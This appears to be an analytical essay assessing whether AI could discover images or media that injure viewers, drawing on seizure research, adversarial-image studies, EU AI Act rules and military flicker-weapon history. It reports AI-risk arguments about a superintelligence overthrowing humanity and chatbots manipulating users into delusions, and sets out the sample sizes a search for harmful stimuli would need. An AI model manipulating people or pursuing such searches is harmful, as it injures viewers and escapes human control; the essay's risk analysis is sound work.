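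The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines two days later. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the guidelines are not binding, and that a separate EU directive already prohibits subliminal advertising in audiovisual media. The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include images hidden inside other images, according to Wiggin, another law firm. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

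An adversarial perturbation could count as a hidden image, but none of these experiments came close to causing significant harm. In each one, the researchers changed people's judgement of which animal or digit a picture showed, or of which of two versions looked more like a cat. They reported no injuries or loss of function. In the 2018 experiment, each person judged between 140 and 950 pictures. The researchers were not looking for injuries, so they could have missed mild effects such as eye strain, but a seizure or collapse would have been hard to overlook.

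The ban is also poorly suited to the hazards Langford imagined. It covers harm that results from a person's distorted decision, and a flashing screen can cause a seizure without the person making any decision.

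## Whether AI could find stronger harmful media

Computer searches have found stimuli that drive neurons past their usual range and slightly change what people see, but no published search was designed to injure anyone. The fear that a more capable AI could find something like Langford's Parrot depends on four premises: much stronger stimuli exist, a search can find them, they work on people who weren't part of the search, and people can't escape or filter them.

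### What writers on AI risk claim

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. They point out that scientists can now design optical illusions that nobody could have invented fifty years ago, because they have learned how the visual cortex handles colour and motion. Scientists understand other parts of the brain much less well. An AI that understood those parts might create "memory illusions", which would make people remember instructions their boss never gave, or "reasoning illusions", which would reliably cause a mistake in reasoning.

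Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Maybe, maybe not" to the question of whether an AI could hack brains like this. Their main argument does not depend on it, and they deliberately leave such illusions out of their story about how an AI could win. A Lawfare review calls their book's central thesis unproven, partly because whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity is an open question.

Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against trusting intuitions about what an AI can't do. In 2006 Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could work out how certain proteins fold, and critics called this fantasy. AlphaFold, a far more limited AI, now predicts the shapes of nearly all natural proteins. But AlphaFold learned from a large public archive of protein structures that scientists had measured. No similar archive exists of images that injure people, and creating one would require hurting people.

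Since at least 2018, AI safety researchers have also debated whether human judgement is reliable only in familiar situations, much as an image classifier is reliable only on pictures like those it was trained on. If so, an AI might find arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, or entertainment that is almost impossible to resist. Sceptics reply that people can use careful reasoning to check their gut reactions. The usual answer is that reasoning and gut reactions can fail together, as they do in cults. This debate is mostly about corrupted values, so it lends little support to the idea that a picture could cause physical injury.

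### Whether much stronger stimuli exist

Human vision evolved without screens, so natural selection had little chance to remove weaknesses that only screens reveal. Photosensitive epilepsy shows that such weaknesses can be serious. In someone with the condition, even a striped tie could cause a convulsion, which a person who had studied only healthy people's vision probably wouldn't predict.

*Optical illusions are out of distribution errors* makes a similar argument about perception. The visual system relies on assumptions about the world, and a picture that breaks one of them can make people see something false. According to *Fooling You, Fooling Me* in Communications of the ACM, researchers have begun to use generative AI to create illusions, so they will probably find more of these errors. But people can see still circles appear to rotate without being injured, so finding more illusions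 would not show that images can cause more injuries.

The experiments on monkeys are more relevant because they changed brain activity directly. One recording site responded much more strongly to altered photographs than to any of the originals, yet the altered photographs looked almost normal to the researchers. A seizure would require far more neurons to fire together, which inhibitory signals normally prevent. Many neurons also adapt, responding less as a stimulus continues.

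These defences can fail. In electroconvulsive therapy, doctors cause a seizure by passing an electric current through the patient's head, and this works in nearly everyone. A healthy brain can therefore have a seizure, but it is uncertain whether anything a person sees could stimulate it strongly enough to cause one.

Clinical flash tests suggest that it would be difficult to make an image that causes seizures in most healthy people, since about 92% of healthy children have no abnormal response even to lamps that are usually much brighter than a screen. The tests use short bursts of plain flashes, so they can't rule out a more provocative combination of colour, pattern and timing. Some of the children who had seizures during the *Pokémon* broadcast did not respond to the standard white lamp. AI optimisation might therefore find images that affect more people than the known ones do.

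Evolution also provides some evidence that no still image can incapacitate. An animal whose markings could disable a predator would have a large advantage, and natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to produce such markings. Some moths have eyespots that briefly startle birds, but no known marking makes a predator collapse. This argument is weaker for flicker and long sequences of images, since a moth's wing can't display everything a screen can.

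### How much feedback a search would need

Even if much stronger stimuli exist, a searcher has to be able to tell whether one version is more harmful than another. Suppose an image harms 1 viewer in 4,000 and a new version would harm twice as many. The standard formula for the number of viewers needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ is the share harmed by the old version (0.00025) and *p*₂ is the share harmed by the new one (0.0005). The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The first part of the formula comes to 7.84, the part in square brackets to 0.00075, and the denominator to 0.0000000625. The answer is about 94,000 viewers per group.

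Comparing just two versions would harm about 24 people in one group and 47 in the other. Most changes to an image would probably make no difference or weaken its effect. If only one change in 100 doubled the harm, testing all 100 would take more than 9 million viewers. Two or three of the useless changes would also appear to increase the harm by chance.

A searcher could test far fewer people by measuring an outcome more common than the harm. The table covers several outcomes, using the same 80% power and 5% false-alarm rate.

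| Outcome measured | Change to detect | Viewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to 1 viewer in 4,000 | 10% increase | 6.6 million |
| Harm to 1 viewer in 4,000 | Doubling | 94,000 |
| Warning sign in 2% of viewers | Doubling | 1,100 |
| Response that varies in strength in every viewer | Increase of half a standard deviation | 63 |

Indirect measures are therefore the best reason to think a search could work, but they help only if they still track the harm as the images become more extreme. Overall brain activity, for example, is easy to measure, but photosensitive seizures seem to be linked to a particular rhythm. A search guided by overall activity might therefore produce vivid pictures that are no more dangerous than the ones it started with. The photoparoxysmal response is a better warning sign, although it occurs only in people who are already photosensitive.

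### Data from large platforms

A large social media company could show two versions of a video to 94,000 people each within minutes. But if a viewer had a seizure, the company would see only that the person stopped watching, which viewers often do for other reasons.

Suppose 1% of viewers would stop watching during the same few seconds anyway, and everyone who is harmed also stops. The company would need about 2.6 million viewers per group to detect a doubling of the harm. Roughly 1,900 people would be harmed, nearly three times the number taken to hospital by ambulance after the *Pokémon* broadcast. Doctors would probably notice the cases if they happened close together, but might miss them if they were spread over months and many countries.

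Platforms are unlikely to accidentally find videos that make viewers ill, because their recommendation software usually favours videos that keep people watching, and a viewer who feels ill tends to leave. The same software could still find material that is hard to stop watching, which is closer to what many AI safety researchers fear.

### Whether a simulated brain could replace viewers

An accurate simulation of the brain would let an AI test millions of images without hurting anyone or alerting doctors. Current models are far from accurate enough. Meta's TRIBE v2 is too slow to represent the rhythms linked to photosensitive seizures, and the model in the monkey experiments predicted larger changes than the researchers found. A search tends to favour images whose effects the model overestimates, so the best results would still need testing on real people.

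*Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that some limits on prediction would remain however intelligent an AI became. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow exponentially. For example, weather forecasts more than about ten days ahead are worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can also behave chaotically. If the same is true of the whole brain, an AI might be unable to predict how a person will respond in some situations, which would make precise, long-term control harder. A simulation of the brain might also have to represent details much smaller than neurons, perhaps even individual proteins.

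No one knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Chaos is also a better argument against long-term control than against immediate injury, because photosensitive seizures begin within seconds and the abnormal response to flashes is highly repeatable in many patients. Someone who wanted to harm a crowd would only need to estimate the share of viewers affected, not predict any one person's thoughts. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable.

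### Attempts to turn flicker into a weapon

Governments have been interested in flickering light for decades, so their results are some evidence of what a deliberate search can achieve. The US Army was investigating it by 1957, judging by the Science News headline *Army Studies Flickering Light as Combat Weapon*.

Aviation researchers studied flicker as a danger to pilots. In *Exposure of men to intermittent photic stimulation under simulated IFR conditions*, Melton, Higgins and colleagues (1966) exposed ten men in a cockpit to a rotating red beacon, a strobe light and propeller flicker, using steam to imitate cloud, and recorded their brain waves. A sample of ten can reveal only common effects, because even if none of ten people has a reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

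In October 1973 the British MP David Owen asked about "photic drive" equipment that could reportedly cause an epileptic fit. A defence minister replied that officials had held brief exploratory talks with the manufacturer, Allen International, but had neither tested the equipment nor agreed to buy it, according to Hansard (1973), the official record of Parliament. Nine days later, the House of Lords discussed the device as a possible alternative to rubber bullets, which had caused serious injuries in Northern Ireland. The defence secretary, Lord Carrington, said it might turn out to be "more promising than at first it appears" (Hansard, 1973). There seems to be no public evidence that Britain ever used it.

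Kill Screen describes a 1998 US Army analysis that cited the *Pokémon* broadcast as proof that light can trigger seizures. The analysis speculated that an electromagnetic pulse might do the same from hundreds of miles away, but stated that nobody had tested this. Such a pulse would act on the brain without the person perceiving anything, so it would not be a cognitive hazard. The broadcast itself would have made a poor weapon, because at most 2 in 10,000 viewers went to hospital.

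The best-documented programme developed the LED Incapacitator, a device like a large torch that flashes coloured lights at several frequencies. The US Department of Homeland Security gave its maker, Intelligent Optical Systems, an $800,000 contract. Early on, the company's president, Bob Lieberman, claimed, "There's one wavelength that gets everybody" (Fox News' *Flashlight weapon makes targets throw up*). If this had been true, the device would have been the first known stimulus of its kind to affect everyone.

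Tests on people in 2008 were less impressive. Some volunteers felt sick but nobody vomited, according to *Strobe Weapons Go Black After 'Immobilization' Tests (Updated)* (2009). Lieberman told CBS News that the bright light temporarily blinds everybody at once. The reporter who tried the device also got a headache, and the broadcast mentioned nausea in other people. American City & County's *Law enforcement flashlight temporarily blinds assailant* quotes a police commander who expected people to wince, squint or turn away. That would help an officer close enough to handcuff them, but it also means people can easily avoid the light.

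Temporary blindness depends mainly on brightness, which an ordinary screen can't match. Acoustic weapons are similarly limited because they injure people through loudness. Research has also focused on brightness. Toet's *High-intensity light sources as optical countermeasures against human operators* (2014) suggests using bright light to disrupt people who are flying aircraft or aiming weapons.

None of these programmes is publicly known to have found a pattern more dangerous than the flicker doctors already knew about. This is only moderate evidence that no such pattern exists, because the known budget was small, the researchers did not have today's brain-encoding models, and a successful result might be secret, as the details of a separate strobe project were when they were classified in 2009. It is still some evidence, because a light that made most people collapse would be very useful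 to police and armies, and it would be hard to use often without anyone noticing.

### Whether the effect would carry over to strangers

Some stimuli affect people whom nobody measured beforehand. Flickering light makes nearly everyone hallucinate. Pictures altered using robust neural networks often led volunteers to name the wrong animal, although the alterations were found without involving those volunteers. These results suggest that an AI could learn a good deal about one person's vision by studying other people or even machines.

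The more serious effects transfer less well between people. Patients with musicogenic epilepsy react to different songs, and most people don't have seizures from music. Even ordinary pictures evoke quite different brain activity in different people.

There are also probably few weaknesses that are both universal and undiscovered. A weakness that nearly everyone shares must come from something nearly all brains have in common, such as the way they process edges or movement. People use these shared abilities all day, and billions have spent years looking at films, games and advertisements. A common, severe reaction would probably have appeared by now unless it needed a very unusual stimulus. A weakness caused by a quirk of one person's brain could stay hidden much longer, but it would not affect anyone else.

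An image could cause a disaster even if it harmed only a small share of viewers. One that seriously harmed 1% of them would be 50 to 100 times as dangerous as the *Pokémon* episode, and would harm a million people if 100 million saw it. This possibility deserves more attention than the Parrot because it is much closer to the known cases.

### Whether people could escape or filter it

A seizure can start too quickly for a person to look away, and it can leave them unable to close the image that caused it. Simultaneous broadcasts are especially dangerous because they can harm many people before anyone can warn them. Most of the *Pokémon* patients had gone to hospital before the first news report. People now watch many videos at different times, so a company would have some chance to remove a harmful one after the first cases, but not if an AI sent it to millions of phones at once.

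Mild effects that build up slowly, such as headset sickness, are easier to study in volunteers, but they also give people more time to escape. Someone searching for sudden, severe effects, which are harder to escape, would injure people with every test.

Existing filters check for known hazards, so they could miss a new one. But a device can weaken some hazards without detecting them, by lowering the contrast, dimming the screen or smoothing out rapid changes. People would probably not accept the worse picture all the time, but they might in an emergency. These measures would also not prevent harm that comes from the meaning of words.

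A brain model accurate enough to find harmful images could also help detect them. Phone makers and platforms could run each video through such a model before showing it to anyone. That would work only if their model were as good as the attacker's and they had enough computing power to check every video. If an AI discovered the effect secretly, the first victims would have no such protection.

### Universal, personal and targeted hazards

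A universal stimulus, which would injure nearly anyone within seconds, is the least plausible of the threats. It would require all four premises to be true in their strongest form, and the flash tests are direct evidence against the most obvious candidate. Nobody can rule it out, because people have tried only a small share of possible stimuli and future AI may understand the brain far better than scientists do now. But nothing found so far suggests that one exists.

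A stimulus made for one person doesn't need to work on anyone else, but finding it would require a great deal of data about that person. Nobody could undergo thousands of harmful tests without noticing, so the search would have to rely on mild reactions or on a very accurate model of that person's brain. The speaker in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* fears this kind of tailored media, but the evidence in the talk is a 2% to 3% bias in people's choices between pictures that were not tailored to them. When other researchers personalised pictures or political arguments, the extra effect was small.

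Tailoring harmful media to one person is more plausible when the harm develops slowly through the meaning of the content. A chatbot can learn about a user over months and respond to each new fear or belief. It can adjust every reply, so it doesn't need to predict the user's thoughts far in advance. The reported delusions show how serious the result can be even when nobody intended it.

This need for constant adjustment may also be a weakness. In the comments on Heninger and Johnson's essay, one reader argues that a chaotic system is easy to steer if you know it well enough, because a tiny push can have a large effect. Another replies that the steering has to continue or the system will drift away. If that is right, and a person's mind is chaotic enough, a few days in the countryside without a phone might weaken an AI's influence. The evidence from delusions is less reassuring, since a firmly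 held belief can persist after the conversation ends.

The attacks on people with epilepsy show that it is already possible to harm a known vulnerable group. These attacks require no new stimulus or model of the brain, because people with epilepsy are far more likely than others to be photosensitive. AI could increase the danger by making such attacks easier and more frequent, even if it never discovered a more harmful image. Safety standards already describe the main hazard, so automatic checks on platforms and phones could prevent much of the harm if companies used them consistently.
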